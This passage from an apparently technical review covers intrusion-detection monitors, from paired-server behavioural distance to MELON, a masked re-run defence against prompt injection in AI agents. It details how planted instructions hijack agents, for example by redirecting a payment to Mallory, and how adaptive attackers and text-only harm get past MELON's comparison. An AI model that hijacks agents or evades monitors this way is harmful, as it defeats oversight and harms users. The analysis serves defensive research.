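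The two operating systems use different system calls, so the detector cannot just check that the traces match. It first groups calls that regularly occur together into phrases. It then uses harmless requests to learn a table of distances between one server's phrases and the other's. The starting distances are based on the designers' knowledge of particular calls and on how often each phrase occurs. The detector lines up the two traces for each training request, shortens the distance between phrases that often fall opposite each other, and repeats both steps until the table stops changing much.

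Lining up the traces may require gaps, because one server can take an extra step that the other does not need. Gao and colleagues borrowed the method from biology, where researchers compare DNA sequences by counting substitutions, insertions and deletions. If s₁ and s₂ are the two traces, the behavioural distance is the smallest total over the possible alignments:

Dist(s₁, s₂) = min Σᵢ dist(s′₁,ᵢ, s′₂,ᵢ)

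Here s′₁ and s′₂ are the traces with gaps added to make them the same length, and dist is the learned table. In an example based on theirs, the distance is 0.1 between matching phrases, 1 between unrelated phrases, and 0.5 between a phrase and a gap.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First server | open | read | (gap) | write | close |
| Second server | open | read | idle | write | close |
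| Distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total is 0.9. Suppose an attacker takes over the first server and makes it open and write to a file, while the second server handles the request as before. The open and write phrases still match, but the other three have no counterpart, so the total rises to 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. A threshold of 1.2 would accept the first pair and raise an alarm at the second.

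The short trace of open and write might be perfectly normal for the first server when it handles some other request, in which case a profile of that server alone would accept it. The comparison accepts it only if the second server is doing something compatible at the same time. If τ is the threshold, the traces open to the attacker are

A(s₂) = {s₁ : Dist(s₁, s₂) ≤ τ}

and mimicry requires a harmful trace in this smaller set. The attacker chooses s₁ after taking over the first server. The second server, which the attacker does not control, produces s₂ in response to the same request. A successful request therefore has to break into one program and also lead the other, by legitimate means, to behave in a way that fits the harm.

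The argument assumes that an attacker cannot take over both servers with one request. Gao and colleagues knew of no attack that could do this to a Linux and a Windows server together. They also assumed that the malicious request would make the second server report a missing page. An attacker with more influence over the second server's response would have more versions of A(s₂) to choose from.

### How well the comparison worked

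Gao and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who knew about it, which was rare at the time. They took a minimal attack, which opens a file and then writes to it, and searched exhaustively for the version hardest for the detector to catch. They assumed that the attacker had a copy of the distance table. With the threshold just strict enough to catch that version, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of harmless requests, depending on the servers. Against an attacker who knew only about an ordinary detector on one server, the threshold could be looser, and false alarms fell to about 0.5% at most.

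The alignment method took little account of order, so reversing both traces left the distance unchanged. *Behavioral Distance Measurement Using Hidden Markov Models* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2006) addressed this with a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and produces an observable symbol in each. The states stand for tasks such as reading a file, and each symbol is a pair of phrases, one from each server, either of which may be a gap. The same pair can be likely in one state and unlikely in another, so its position in the trace now matters.

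The detector calculates the probability that the model would produce the two traces together, and raises an alarm if it is too low. It builds up the answer from shorter pieces. Let α(u, v, i) be the probability that the model has produced exactly the first u phrases of one trace and the first v of the other, and is now in state i. The last symbol must have added a phrase to the first trace, to the second or to both, so

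α(u, v, i) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ [α(u−1, v, j)·bᵢ(xᵤ, gap) + α(u, v−1, j)·bᵢ(gap, yᵥ) + α(u−1, v−1, j)·bᵢ(xᵤ, yᵥ)]

where aⱼᵢ is the probability of moving from state j to state i, bᵢ is the probability of producing a given pair in state i, and xᵤ and yᵥ are the latest phrases. The work grows with the product of the two trace lengths and the square of the number of states. In the experiments there were between 10 and 33 states, and the calculation was slightly faster than the alignment method.

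Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on nine pairings of web servers, with each server in turn as the victim. The new method raised fewer false alarms in 14 of the 18 cases and the same number in the other four. It raised none in ten of the 18. However, they had no efficient way to find the attack that was hardest to catch, so they set the threshold using an estimate. Catching a better-disguised attack might have required a stricter threshold and caused more false alarms.

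All these requests came from test programs. *Beyond Output Voting* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2009) used recorded traffic from working servers. In one configuration, the detector raised three false alarms in more than two million web requests. On a game server, it raised 14 in 39,000 events.

| Version | Requests | False alarms | Loss of throughput | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 2005 | Generated | 0% to 2.2% | 24.3% | Two servers with output voting |
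| Alignment, repeated in 2006 | Generated | 0% to 6.4% | Not measured | |
| Hidden Markov model, 2006 | Generated | 0% to 1.44% | Under 20% | Two servers with output voting |
| Hidden Markov model, 2009 | Recorded web traffic | As few as 3 in over 2 million | About 50% | One unprotected server on the same machine |

The jump in overhead in 2009 is largely due to a different baseline. The earlier figures leave out the overhead of a second server, which an organisation already using output voting would run anyway. For everyone else, the 2009 figure is the relevant one. Most of the remaining overhead in 2005 came from making users wait for the comparison. When a separate machine did the calculation and the servers replied without waiting, throughput fell by only 3.6%, but the detector could then only report an attack, not stop it.

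Gao and colleagues also listed attacks that would not affect the distance, because the detector compared only which calls the servers made. An attacker could change a call's argument, or change data inside the program so that its usual calls had the wrong effect.

MELON also compares two runs, but it treats agreement as suspicious because its second run lacks the user's request. The older detector treats a difference as suspicious, since two servers that receive the same request should do the same job. It needs two programs that do not share a weakness, whereas MELON runs the same model twice and relies on the planted instruction working both times.

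### Variants built to disagree

Off-the-shelf servers differ by accident, so nothing guarantees that a given attack will fail on one of them. N-variant systems, which Cox, Evans and colleagues introduced in 2006, are a stricter form of the same idea. They mechanically transform one program into versions that cannot all satisfy the conditions for a certain type of attack. For example, two versions can use separate ranges of memory addresses, so that any address valid in one is invalid in the other. An attack that depends on a particular address will then crash at least one of them, and the monitor will detect the crash.

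Unlike the padding of Bruschi and colleagues, this protection does not depend on a secret, because an attacker who knows both versions in full still cannot find an address that works in both. However, the guarantee covers only the type of attack the designers planned for, and the method usually requires a special compiler or a tool that rewrites the compiled program. Behavioural distance offers no such guarantee, but it works with unmodified servers and may catch attacks nobody anticipated.

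### Searching for what a model misses

Designers also needed a way to tell whether a model was good enough. One early measure was the average number of dangerous calls a model would allow next over a run of the program. Giffin, Jha and Miller (2006), in *Automated Discovery of Mimicry Attacks*, objected that this measure covers only the next call, while an attacker may make many harmless calls before a dangerous one. The score also depends on which harmless run the tester chooses.

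Wagner and Soto's test covered only the attacks written into M, the set of attack traces. Giffin and colleagues addressed this gap by defining an attack by its result. They wrote a simplified description of the operating system's security settings, specified how each system call changes them, and marked certain settings as unsafe. Any trace that leads to an unsafe setting then belongs to M, even if no one has thought of it before.

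A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. Giffin and colleagues used one to look for unsafe settings that an intrusion detector would allow. If the checker finds one, it reports a trace that produces the setting and that the detector accepts. If an exhaustive search finds none, it has proved that the detector's model excludes every trace with that effect. They applied the method to stide profiles of four programs, including the FTP server that Wagner and Soto had studied. The checker took about two seconds or less to rediscover the mimicry attacks that researchers had found by hand, and up to 75 seconds to prove that a profile excluded an attack.

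A tester can check a reported attack by running it on an isolated machine, but a proof that no attack exists holds only for the simplified operating system, which the group wrote by hand and did not prove accurate. The method assumes an attacker who can make a program issue any calls from any point. A proof against that attacker also covers weaker ones, but some of the reported attacks may be impossible in practice.

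Defenders can use the method to check routinely whether each new profile allows mimicry, instead of arguing about whether it is possible. Giffin and colleagues hoped to use it to compare detector designs, but by 2006 they had applied it only to stide.

### From single programs to whole machines

*Probabilistic Program Modeling for High-Precision Anomaly Classification* (2015) introduced STILO, which builds a program's profile from two sources that earlier designers had mostly kept separate. It takes its initial probabilities from an analysis of the program's code, then adjusts them by observing the program as it runs. Its tests included real exploits that reuse a program's existing code instead of inserting new code. STILO's detection accuracy was up to 28 times better than that of an earlier detector based on a hidden Markov model.

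Other researchers developed detectors that monitor the whole machine instead of one program. These detectors build a provenance graph, which records which processes started other processes and which files and network connections each one used. The graph can connect steps of an intrusion that look harmless separately, such as one program downloading a file and another later using it. A detector learns what normal graphs look like and flags unusual ones. In 2023, Akul Goyal and colleagues reported that mimicry attacks could evade several published detectors of this kind.

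## MELON and the masked re-run, February 2025

The detectors that monitored whole machines still needed a learned profile of normal behaviour. MELON (short for "masked re-execution and tool comparison") needs only a second run of the same agent, made while the first is still under way. Zhu and colleagues released it in February 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Unlike Gao and colleagues' paired servers, MELON raises an alarm when the two runs match.

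The group made the usual assumptions about the attacker. They also assumed that the defender can read all the inputs and outputs of the agent's model but cannot retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. Most companies that build agents on a commercial model are in that position.

### The premise

Let u be the user's request, a₁:ₜ the agent's actions so far and o₁:ₜ the tool results so far, and write o′ for results that contain a planted instruction. Zhu and colleagues start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action hardly depends on the request or on what the agent has already done:

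P(aₜ₊₁ | u, a₁:ₜ, o′₁:ₜ) ≈ P(aₜ₊₁ | o′₁:ₜ)

In a harmless run, the action becomes much less likely once the request is gone:

P(aₜ₊₁ | u, a₁:ₜ, o₁:ₜ) ≫ P(aₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ)

With made-up numbers for the transfer to Alice, an agent might pay her with probability 0.95 when it has the request and her contact record, and 0.01 when it has only the record. If the record also contains an instruction to pay Mallory and the agent follows it, the agent might pay Mallory with probability 0.9 when it has the request and the record, and 0.85 when it has only the record.

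Neither relation is guaranteed to hold. The one for harmless runs fails whenever the user delegates the decision itself, for example by asking the agent to work through a to-do list, because the list alone is then enough to produce the action. The one for hijacked runs describes the successful attacks that the group had observed, and future attacks may be different.

Commercial models do not usually provide the probabilities of whole actions, so MELON cannot check these relations directly. Instead, it samples one action from the agent with the request and one without, and compares them.

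### Building the masked re-run

Zhu and colleagues found that simply deleting the user's request and running the model on the tool results alone is a poor way to get the second action. Without a request, the model may treat the tool results as examples of a pattern and continue it with more or less arbitrary calls. The monitor misses an attack if these calls differ from the attacker's task in a hijacked run, and it raises a false alarm if they happen to match the user's task in a harmless run.

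MELON therefore replaces the request with a neutral one and merges all the tool results into a single text. The neutral request presents this text as a file for the model to summarise. Before writing the summary, the model should follow any instructions in the file, without repeating calls that the file already records. Two short worked examples come first, one in which the content has no instructions and the model makes no call, and one in which the model carries out an instruction in the content.

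The premise compares an agent that has the user's request with one that has no request, but the masked re-run has a request that invites the model to obey whatever it reads. The re-run therefore shows what an obedient model would do with the outside content, and an alarm means that the real agent is about to do something very similar. The invitation makes sense because a cautious second run might refuse an instruction that had fooled the first. However, an ordinary instruction in a harmless document can also produce a tool call in the re-run.

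The two runs may also make the same tool call at different steps. In the original run, the agent may finish the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. In the masked re-run, it has no user task, so it goes straight to the planted instruction. A monitor that compared the runs only step by step would miss the match, so MELON keeps a cache H of every tool call the masked re-run has proposed so far and compares each new call in the original run with all of them.

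MELON compares only the tool calls and ignores the text around them. An agent that obeys the same planted instruction in two runs often makes the same call but describes it in different words.

### The alarm rule

Before comparing two calls, MELON turns each into a line of text with the tool's name and its arguments. For an email it keeps only the recipients, and for a payment the recipient and the amount. For every other tool it keeps all the arguments. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then converts each line. If φ(c) is the list for a call c in the original run and φ(h) is the list for a cached call h, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

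sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

Identical lines score 1. Zhu and colleagues preferred this to an exact match because two runs can phrase the same harmful call slightly differently.

Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the latest tool results and proposes its next tool calls, which MELON holds back.
2. The same model reads the merged tool results with the neutral request. MELON adds any calls it proposes to the cache but never executes them.
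3. MELON calculates the similarity between each proposed call and each cached call.
4. If any pair scores above 0.8, MELON raises an alarm and ends the run. Otherwise the proposed calls go ahead.

A simpler monitor could raise an alarm whenever the masked re-run made any call. Zhu and colleagues rejected this design because many planted instructions fail. When the real agent ignores an instruction that the masked re-run obeys, there is no reason to interrupt the user's work.

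### Alice and Mallory

In the example from Ahad and colleagues, the agent first looks up Alice's account number. No outside content has arrived at that point, so the comparison has nothing to check until the lookup returns a result.

| Case | Original run proposes | Calls in the cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Pay Alice | None | Payment goes ahead |
| Agent obeys the planted instruction at once | Pay Mallory | Pay Mallory | Alarm |
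| Agent serves the user first | Pay Alice | Pay Mallory | Payment goes ahead |
| The same run, one step later | Pay Mallory | Pay Mallory | Alarm |
| Agent ignores the planted instruction | Pay Alice | Pay Mallory | Payment goes ahead |

In the clean run, the masked re-run receives Alice's record, finds no instruction in it and writes a summary. The cache stays empty, so the original run's payment matches nothing. In the other cases, the lookup result also contains the instruction to pay Mallory. The masked re-run follows it, so the payment to Mallory enters the cache before the original run has paid anyone.

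Two of the rows depend on the embedding model distinguishing a payment to Alice from a payment to Mallory. Both calls use the same tool and could have the same amount, so the lines may differ only in the recipient. If the pair scored above 0.8, MELON would stop a legitimate payment. Zhu and colleagues give this sort of confusion as the reason lower thresholds reduce utility under attack.

### Results on AgentDojo

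The group tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, using three models as the agent and four stock phrasings of the planted instruction. The attack figures are averages over the four phrasings.

| Agent's model | Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.06% | 80.41% | 69.08% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.24% | 68.04% | 58.78% |
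| o3-mini | None | 15.78% | 57.73% | 46.50% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 0.95% | 50.52% | 36.29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 28.50% | 74.88% | 54.65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 1.27% | 63.92% | 46.30% |

The averages for GPT-4o combine four phrasings with very different success rates. Three of them succeeded in only 3.5% to 5.6% of cases with no defence, and in none with MELON. The fourth, which presents the planted instruction as an important message from the user, succeeded in 51.03% of cases (321) with no defence and 0.95% (6) with MELON. Most of the evidence for MELON on GPT-4o therefore comes from one phrasing, although the effect on it is very large. The test was also static, because the group took the phrasings from earlier work and none was written with MELON in mind.

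On harmless tasks, GPT-4o's benign utility fell from 80.41% to 68.04%, or from 78 of the 97 tasks completed to 66. Under the strongest phrasing, utility fell from 54.05% to 32.91%. Part of that loss probably comes from runs in which the agent would have completed both the user's task and the attacker's, because MELON ends the whole run when it raises an alarm. With no defence, utility and attack success under this phrasing add up to more than 100%, so at least 5% of cases must have counted towards both.

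MELON improved on the best text detector in the comparison more in utility under attack than in stopping attacks. That detector used GPT-4o to check whether each tool result contained an injected instruction. It kept average attack success to 1.27% and flagged no harmless runs, but its utility under attack was only 20.83% because it halted runs that the attack would not have hijacked.

Zhu and colleagues also combined MELON with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every tool result. Repetition alone left average attack success at 9.18%, while the combination reduced it to 0.32%. Benign utility recovered to 76.29%, or 74 tasks. The combination let through two more attacks out of 629 than MELON alone under the strongest phrasing, and no more under the others. These figures suggest that a company that could accept MELON's drawbacks would do better to use both defences.

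### Which parts do the work

The group removed design choices one at a time to find out which ones mattered, repeating the test each time with GPT-4o and the strongest phrasing. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.95% | 6 | 68.04% |
| No cache | 1.75% | 11 | 67.01% |
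| User's request deleted, not replaced | 2.70% | 17 | 69.07% |
| Text compared along with tool calls | 17.33% | 109 | 78.35% |

In the ablation, restricting the comparison to tool calls had by far the largest effect. When the text was compared too, MELON raised the alarm much less often, so over a hundred more attacks got through, but ten more harmless tasks succeeded. The neutral request and the cache each stopped a few attacks. Zhu and colleagues introduced the neutral request partly to reduce false alarms, but the ablation does not support that, because benign utility was one task higher without it.

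Attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.43% when the group reworded the neutral request or replaced the summary with sentiment analysis, grammar checking or translation. It stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% when they varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The threshold probably matters little because most pairs of calls are either nearly identical or clearly different, so few fall within that range.

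That flat stretch doesn't show what happens at thresholds below 0.5. The sample configuration that Zhu and colleagues published with their code sets the threshold to 0.1, while the paper uses 0.8. A team that copied the configuration without checking might test a different monitor from the one in the paper.

The masked re-run roughly doubles the number of model calls, and so the bill for a company that pays by use. The group expected little extra delay beyond the time needed to compute the embeddings, because the re-run can happen in parallel with the original. In a later comparison in *AttriGuard* (2026), He, Zhu and colleagues measured runs about 44% longer with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and about twice as long with Llama-3.3-70B.

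### False alarms

MELON flagged nine of the 97 harmless runs with GPT-4o, a false positive rate of 9.28%, though the appendix's breakdown by workplace adds up to eight. Zhu and colleagues found that in every case the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from outside content. They argue that these cases are real security risks, not detector mistakes, because the user has given unverified content control over the agent.

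The argument is stronger for some cases than for others. In one, a user asks the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list. Anyone who can edit the page can then direct the agent, so a warning seems reasonable. The argument is weaker when a user asks the agent to pay the December bill, which contains an ordinary instruction to transfer a given amount to a certain bank account. The masked re-run follows that instruction and makes the same payment as the original run, so MELON stops the payment.

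An attacker who could alter the bill could redirect the money. But MELON would raise the same alarm for the genuine bill and the altered one, so the alarm doesn't help the user tell them apart. The payment to Alice doesn't trigger the alarm only because the contact record contains an account number but no request to use it. If the bank's tool had returned the same number in a payment request, MELON would probably have stopped that transfer too.

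These errors follow from MELON's premise, so a better embedding model or a different threshold would not remove them. MELON measures whether an action depends on the user's request, and in these tasks the actions barely do, even though the user authorised them. The error rate in real use depends on how often people ask agents to pay bills or work through lists. AgentDojo's tasks are not a sample of real use, so 9.28% is a poor estimate of that rate.

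### What MELON missed

Zhu and colleagues also reviewed 66 attacks that had evaded detection across the three models and sorted them into four groups. By their description, all 66 used the strongest phrasing.

| Reason for the miss | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was in the agent's text and needed no tool call | 72.73% | 48 |
| The original run used results it already had, while the masked re-run requested them again | 15.15% | 10 |
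| The agent invented information instead of calling a tool for it | 6.06% | 4 |
| The agent called a tool that did not exist | 6.06% | 4 |

The total is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the success rates for that phrasing imply only 22 successful attacks across the three models. The review may have included partly completed attacks, which the main results count as failures, or runs from other versions of the monitor. The shares are therefore useful for understanding how MELON fails, but not for estimating how often it does.

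Most of the misses were attacks in which the agent caused harm through what it told the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. The original run then contains no harmful tool call for the masked re-run to match. Monitors with quite different designs have the same gap. In tests of *ROPE* (2026), a defence that checks the origin of tool arguments, 23 of the 51 static attacks that still succeeded caused harm only through the agent's message. Such attacks rely on the user to take the last step. The user may notice that something is wrong, but one who trusts the agent may well act on its advice.

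In the other three groups, the attack had affected the original run, but the two runs did not make matching calls. Nobody had designed these attacks to produce a mismatch, so they show that a hijacked run can pass the monitor by accident. They are the closest thing in the MELON paper to evidence about mimicry.

### The error bounds

The published title calls MELON a "provable defense". The proof concerns an extended version that makes n masked re-runs instead of one, each with a different neutral request. If dᵢ is the similarity between the original action and the action in masked re-run i, the extended monitor raises an alarm when the average similarity is above a threshold θ:

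(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n > θ

Let μ_B be the expected similarity when the original action is harmless and μ_V the expected similarity when the agent is hijacked. Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. If μ_B < θ < μ_V, then

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

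Both bounds shrink exponentially as n grows. In the paper's example, μ_B = 0.3, μ_V = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100. The exponent is −2 × 100 × 0.2² = −8, and e⁻⁸ is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The paper prints 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which looks like an arithmetic slip and does not affect the argument.

More importantly, the bound is almost uninformative when n is small. The next table uses the same means and threshold, and assumes that each masked re-run uses as much compute as the original run.

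| Masked re-runs | Bound on each error rate | Model calls compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 2 times |
| 10 | 0.45 | 11 times |
| 50 | 0.018 | 51 times |
| 100 | 0.00034 | 101 times |

The group's experiments used a single masked re-run, for which the formula guarantees only that the monitor misses no more than 92% of attacks. The measured results were far better, but the proof does not explain them. A version with a useful guarantee would cost too much to run in almost any application.

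Even with a hundred re-runs, the guarantee holds only if the scores are independent and the expected similarity is above the threshold. Zhu and colleagues do not specify what the expectation averages over, and whether these conditions are plausible depends on that.

Suppose first that μ_V is an average over all attacks. A mean of 0.7 could then mean that 70% of attacks produce a perfect match in every masked re-run and the other 30% never produce a match. Each attack would get the same score every time, so a hundred re-runs would catch no more attacks than one. The monitor would miss 30% of attacks, while the formula gives an upper limit of 0.034%. The formula fails here because every masked re-run uses the same model to read the same text, so the scores are not independent.

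Weaker dependence also limits what repetition can achieve. For n yes-or-no scores, each positive with probability p and with an average correlation of ρ between them, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of their average as

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

As n grows, this variance falls towards p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero. The n scores carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent scores, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

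Zhu and colleagues reported no measurement of ρ for masked re-runs, but other researchers have measured it for panels of language models that judge answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten such judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a nine-model panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and this figure was stable across prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

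At a correlation of 0.206, a hundred masked re-runs would provide less evidence than five independent ones. With five independent re-runs, the bound on missed attacks is 0.67. These numbers may not carry over exactly, because judging answers is a different task from following instructions in a file. If anything, masked re-runs should be more alike than the members of those panels, because they all use the same model. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports a related error in software that checks agents' actions against a policy. A method that assumed independent inputs consistently understated the worst-case risk.

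The proof is more convincing if μ_V refers to one fixed attack. The remaining randomness then comes from the model's sampling and the choice of neutral requests, so independence is a much more reasonable assumption. But the bound then applies only to attacks whose expected similarity is above the threshold. A guarantee against any attacker would require every attack they could write to meet that condition, and a benchmark average cannot show that.

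For an attack whose expected similarity is below the threshold, extra masked re-runs actually make matters worse. The same inequality then limits the chance of catching it:

P(caught) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_V)²)

If the expected similarity is 0.3, a hundred re-runs catch the attack at most 0.034% of the time. The clearest example is an attack that does harm through text, because the original run has no harmful call to match, whatever neutral request the monitor uses. For the bill, by contrast, more re-runs make the false alarm almost certain if the expected similarity is above the threshold.

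The expected similarity also depends partly on the attacker. Unlike the second server in Gao and colleagues' design, MELON's masked re-run receives the same planted text as the original run, so the attacker has some influence over both the reference and the behaviour being tested. The bounds treat μ_V as a fixed property of the monitor, which is reasonable only if no one is trying to change it.

Wagner and Soto's search could prove that a detector accepted no trace in a stated set of attacks. MELON's bounds include no comparable search, so they don't show whether an attacker can bring the similarity below the threshold. He et al. later tried this on 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and attack success against MELON rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 82% with an adaptive attacker.

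## Testing monitors against attackers who adapt, 2025 to 2026

MELON's 0% and 82% results come from the same 61 cases, agent and monitor, and differ only in the attacker. Let r(x) be the probability that an attack with text x succeeds against the monitored agent. A static test estimates the average of r over a set of texts chosen beforehand. An attacker who adapts needs to find only one text with a high r, and such a text can exist even when the average is close to zero.

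### What zero successes can establish

Three of Zhu and colleagues' four phrasings never succeeded against MELON with GPT-4o, in 629 cases each. If the true success rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no successes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 629, the limit is 0.48%. This assumes that the cases are independent, which is generous because they combine 97 user tasks with only 27 injection tasks. If the outcome depended entirely on the injection task, there would be 27 independent observations and the limit would rise to 10.5%.

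MELON also had few successful attacks to stop. With no defence, the weakest of the three phrasings succeeded in 22 of the 629 cases (3.50%). If the same 22 attacks would have worked in the MELON run, the monitor missed none of them, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 12.7%. Attacks succeed even less often against stronger models. In *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's "important message" attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5.

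An attacker who succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.48%, 200 tries give a 61% chance of success and 500 give 91%. Zero successes in 629 cases is therefore compatible with a monitor that an attacker with 200 tries would probably get past.

These limits apply only to attacks of the kind tested. An attacker who adapts to the monitor produces a different distribution of attacks, so results from a fixed set of attacks set no limit on that attacker's success rate.

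### The 61-case comparison

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) and reached attack success rates above 90% against most of them. Their attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

In the AttriGuard paper, He and colleagues ran fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases, which allows a closer comparison. They drew 61 cases at random from AgentDojo and gave an attacker who knew the defence up to 200 attempts at each. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

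AttriGuard re-runs the agent with the user's request unchanged but outside content rewritten to weaken any commands in it. For each agent model, the AttriGuard paper compares this monitor with the three defences that had done best in static tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, those were MELON, PIGuard (a trained text classifier) and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to delete injected instructions before the agent reads the content.

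| Defence | Fixed attacks | Up to 200 attempts | 95% interval | Up to 500 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% (0 cases) | 81.97% (50) | 71% to 90% | 90.16% (55) | 80% to 95% |
| PIGuard | 4.92% (3) | 52.46% (32) | 40% to 64% | 57.38% (35) | 45% to 69% |
| PromptArmor | 0% (0) | 29.51% (18) | 20% to 42% | 31.15% (19) | 21% to 44% |
| AttriGuard | 0% (0) | 6.56% (4) | 3% to 16% | 6.56% (4) | 3% to 16% |

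The case counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. With only 61 cases the intervals are wide, but those for MELON, PromptArmor and AttriGuard do not overlap, so the order of those three is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases He and colleagues sampled. The intervals account only for this sampling variation, and a better attacker could raise any of the figures.

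Static results would have been a bad guide to choosing among the three older defences, because MELON did best in the full static test with Gemini but worst against the adaptive attacker. Average attack success in that static test was 0.26% against MELON, 0.54% against PromptArmor and 0.85% against PIGuard.

The attacker's success against MELON was probably not just luck over 200 attempts. The median successful attack took 10.5 attempts, so 25 of the 50 successes came within the first ten. If each attempt had a constant 0.48% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed in fewer than 5% of cases, or about three of the 61.

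In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) directly tested the difference between learning and repetition. They pitted attacking models against defending models in 21 scenarios. In the first round, attackers won between 0% and 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds they had won between 7.9% and 16.8%, and the rate was still rising. The defending models had no tools and no behaviour monitor, so these rates do not apply to MELON.

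Some of that rise could be luck. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest defender, repeating the first-round rate 15 times would give about 13%. A control experiment on three scenarios is better evidence that attackers adapted. With a limit of 15 attempts for both groups, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none of 36.

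AttriGuard's lead may be overstated, because He and colleagues were testing their own monitor and ran it at a stricter setting than in their main static tests. It's also hard to know whether an attacker has put equal effort into every defence. The comparison probably wasn't biased against MELON, though. For their static tests, He and colleagues had removed the 62 of 944 AgentDojo cases in which the harm was only in the agent's text or the user had left the whole decision to outside content. If they drew the 61 cases from the remainder, harm through text, which was MELON's largest known gap, didn't contribute to the 82%.

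### The premise that failed

MELON assumes that a hijacked agent will do nearly the same thing if the user's request is removed. It tests whether the attacker's action is likely without the request, but an attack succeeds if the action is likely with the request present. In attacks written without the monitor in mind, when one probability was high the other usually was too, so testing one was a good substitute for testing the other.

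Those attacks consistently showed low user dependence, but a hijack does not by definition require it. An attack succeeds once the agent has carried out the attacker's task, regardless of what the agent would have done under a different request.

In Wagner and Soto's terms, M is the set of trajectories in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, and A is the set that MELON accepts. The fixed attacks came from a part of M almost entirely outside A. The 50 successful cases show that A and M overlap. They are also stronger evidence than Wagner and Soto had for their FTP trace, because these attacks ran against a working monitor.

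He and colleagues do not break down the 50 misses by cause. The masked re-run may have made no harmful call, or one that differed too much from the original.

Wagner and Soto could search every trace in their 2002 model, but nobody can search every text an agent might read. In the 57 cases where AttriGuard held, one attacker failed within 500 attempts. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that no successful attack exists.

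A defender can do better when the harm is easy to describe exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The defender in that test knew which secrets to protect, but nobody can list every harmful payment or email in advance.

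### A static rerun with a different answer

MELON's results against static attacks have not always been reproduced either. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, Zhu and colleagues had reported that MELON cut average attack success from 28.50% to 1.27%, a reduction of about 96%. In tests by He and colleagues, it cut attack success only from 15.48% to 10.46%, a reduction of about a third.

The choice of attack phrasings does not seem to explain the gap. Two of the four phrasings appeared in both studies, and MELON's worst result for any phrasing on Llama was 2.86% in the original paper, while its best in the rerun was 7.14%. Sampling error is not a plausible cause either, because the rerun covered 882 cases for each phrasing.

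The sample configuration, which sets MELON's threshold to 0.1, is unlikely to explain the rerun's result, because a lower threshold makes more pairs of calls count as matches and so should stop more attacks. MELON interfered less in general in the rerun, where it reduced benign utility by 5 percentage points, compared with 11 in the original.

A difference in how the two teams ran Llama seems more likely. Even with no defence, the model completed 74.88% of harmless tasks in the first study and 59.78% in the second. He and colleagues found that Llama often wrote slightly malformed tool calls, such as ones missing a closing brace, that the software could not read. MELON needs a readable call from both runs, so if the masked re-run's call was malformed, the cache would have nothing to match and the attack would get through. This is a guess, since neither paper reports how often it happened.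 MELON was evidently doing the re-run, because it nearly doubled the number of input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

The same team's static result for MELON on Gemini was close to the original paper's figures for GPT-4o, so the problem may be specific to Llama or to this team's setup. Anyone deploying MELON would need to test it on their own agent, since a good result on one model does not guarantee the same on another.

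### Low attack success and lost work

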